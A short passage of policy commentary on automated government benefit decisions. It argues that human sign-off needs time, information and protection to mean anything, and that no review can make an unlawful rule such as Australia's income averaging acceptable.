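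Human sign-off is preferable when a decision accuses someone, could cause harm that money can't repair, or involves important evidence outside the database, such as an employer's weekly payslips. The official must have time to read the case, information the software lacks, and protection if she disagrees with the software. If officials lack these, the agency should hire more staff or send them fewer cases. If it can do neither, it should at least stop presenting the outcome as an official's judgement, and it shouldn't use the software for accusations.

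Neither human sign-off nor direct decision by machine can make an unlawful rule acceptable. If Australia had required a caseworker to sign off each debt calculated by averaging income, the caseworker would probably have checked the arithmetic and signed, as Michigan's staff seem to have done with quarterly wages. Someone with the power to reject the rule has to examine it before anybody applies it.
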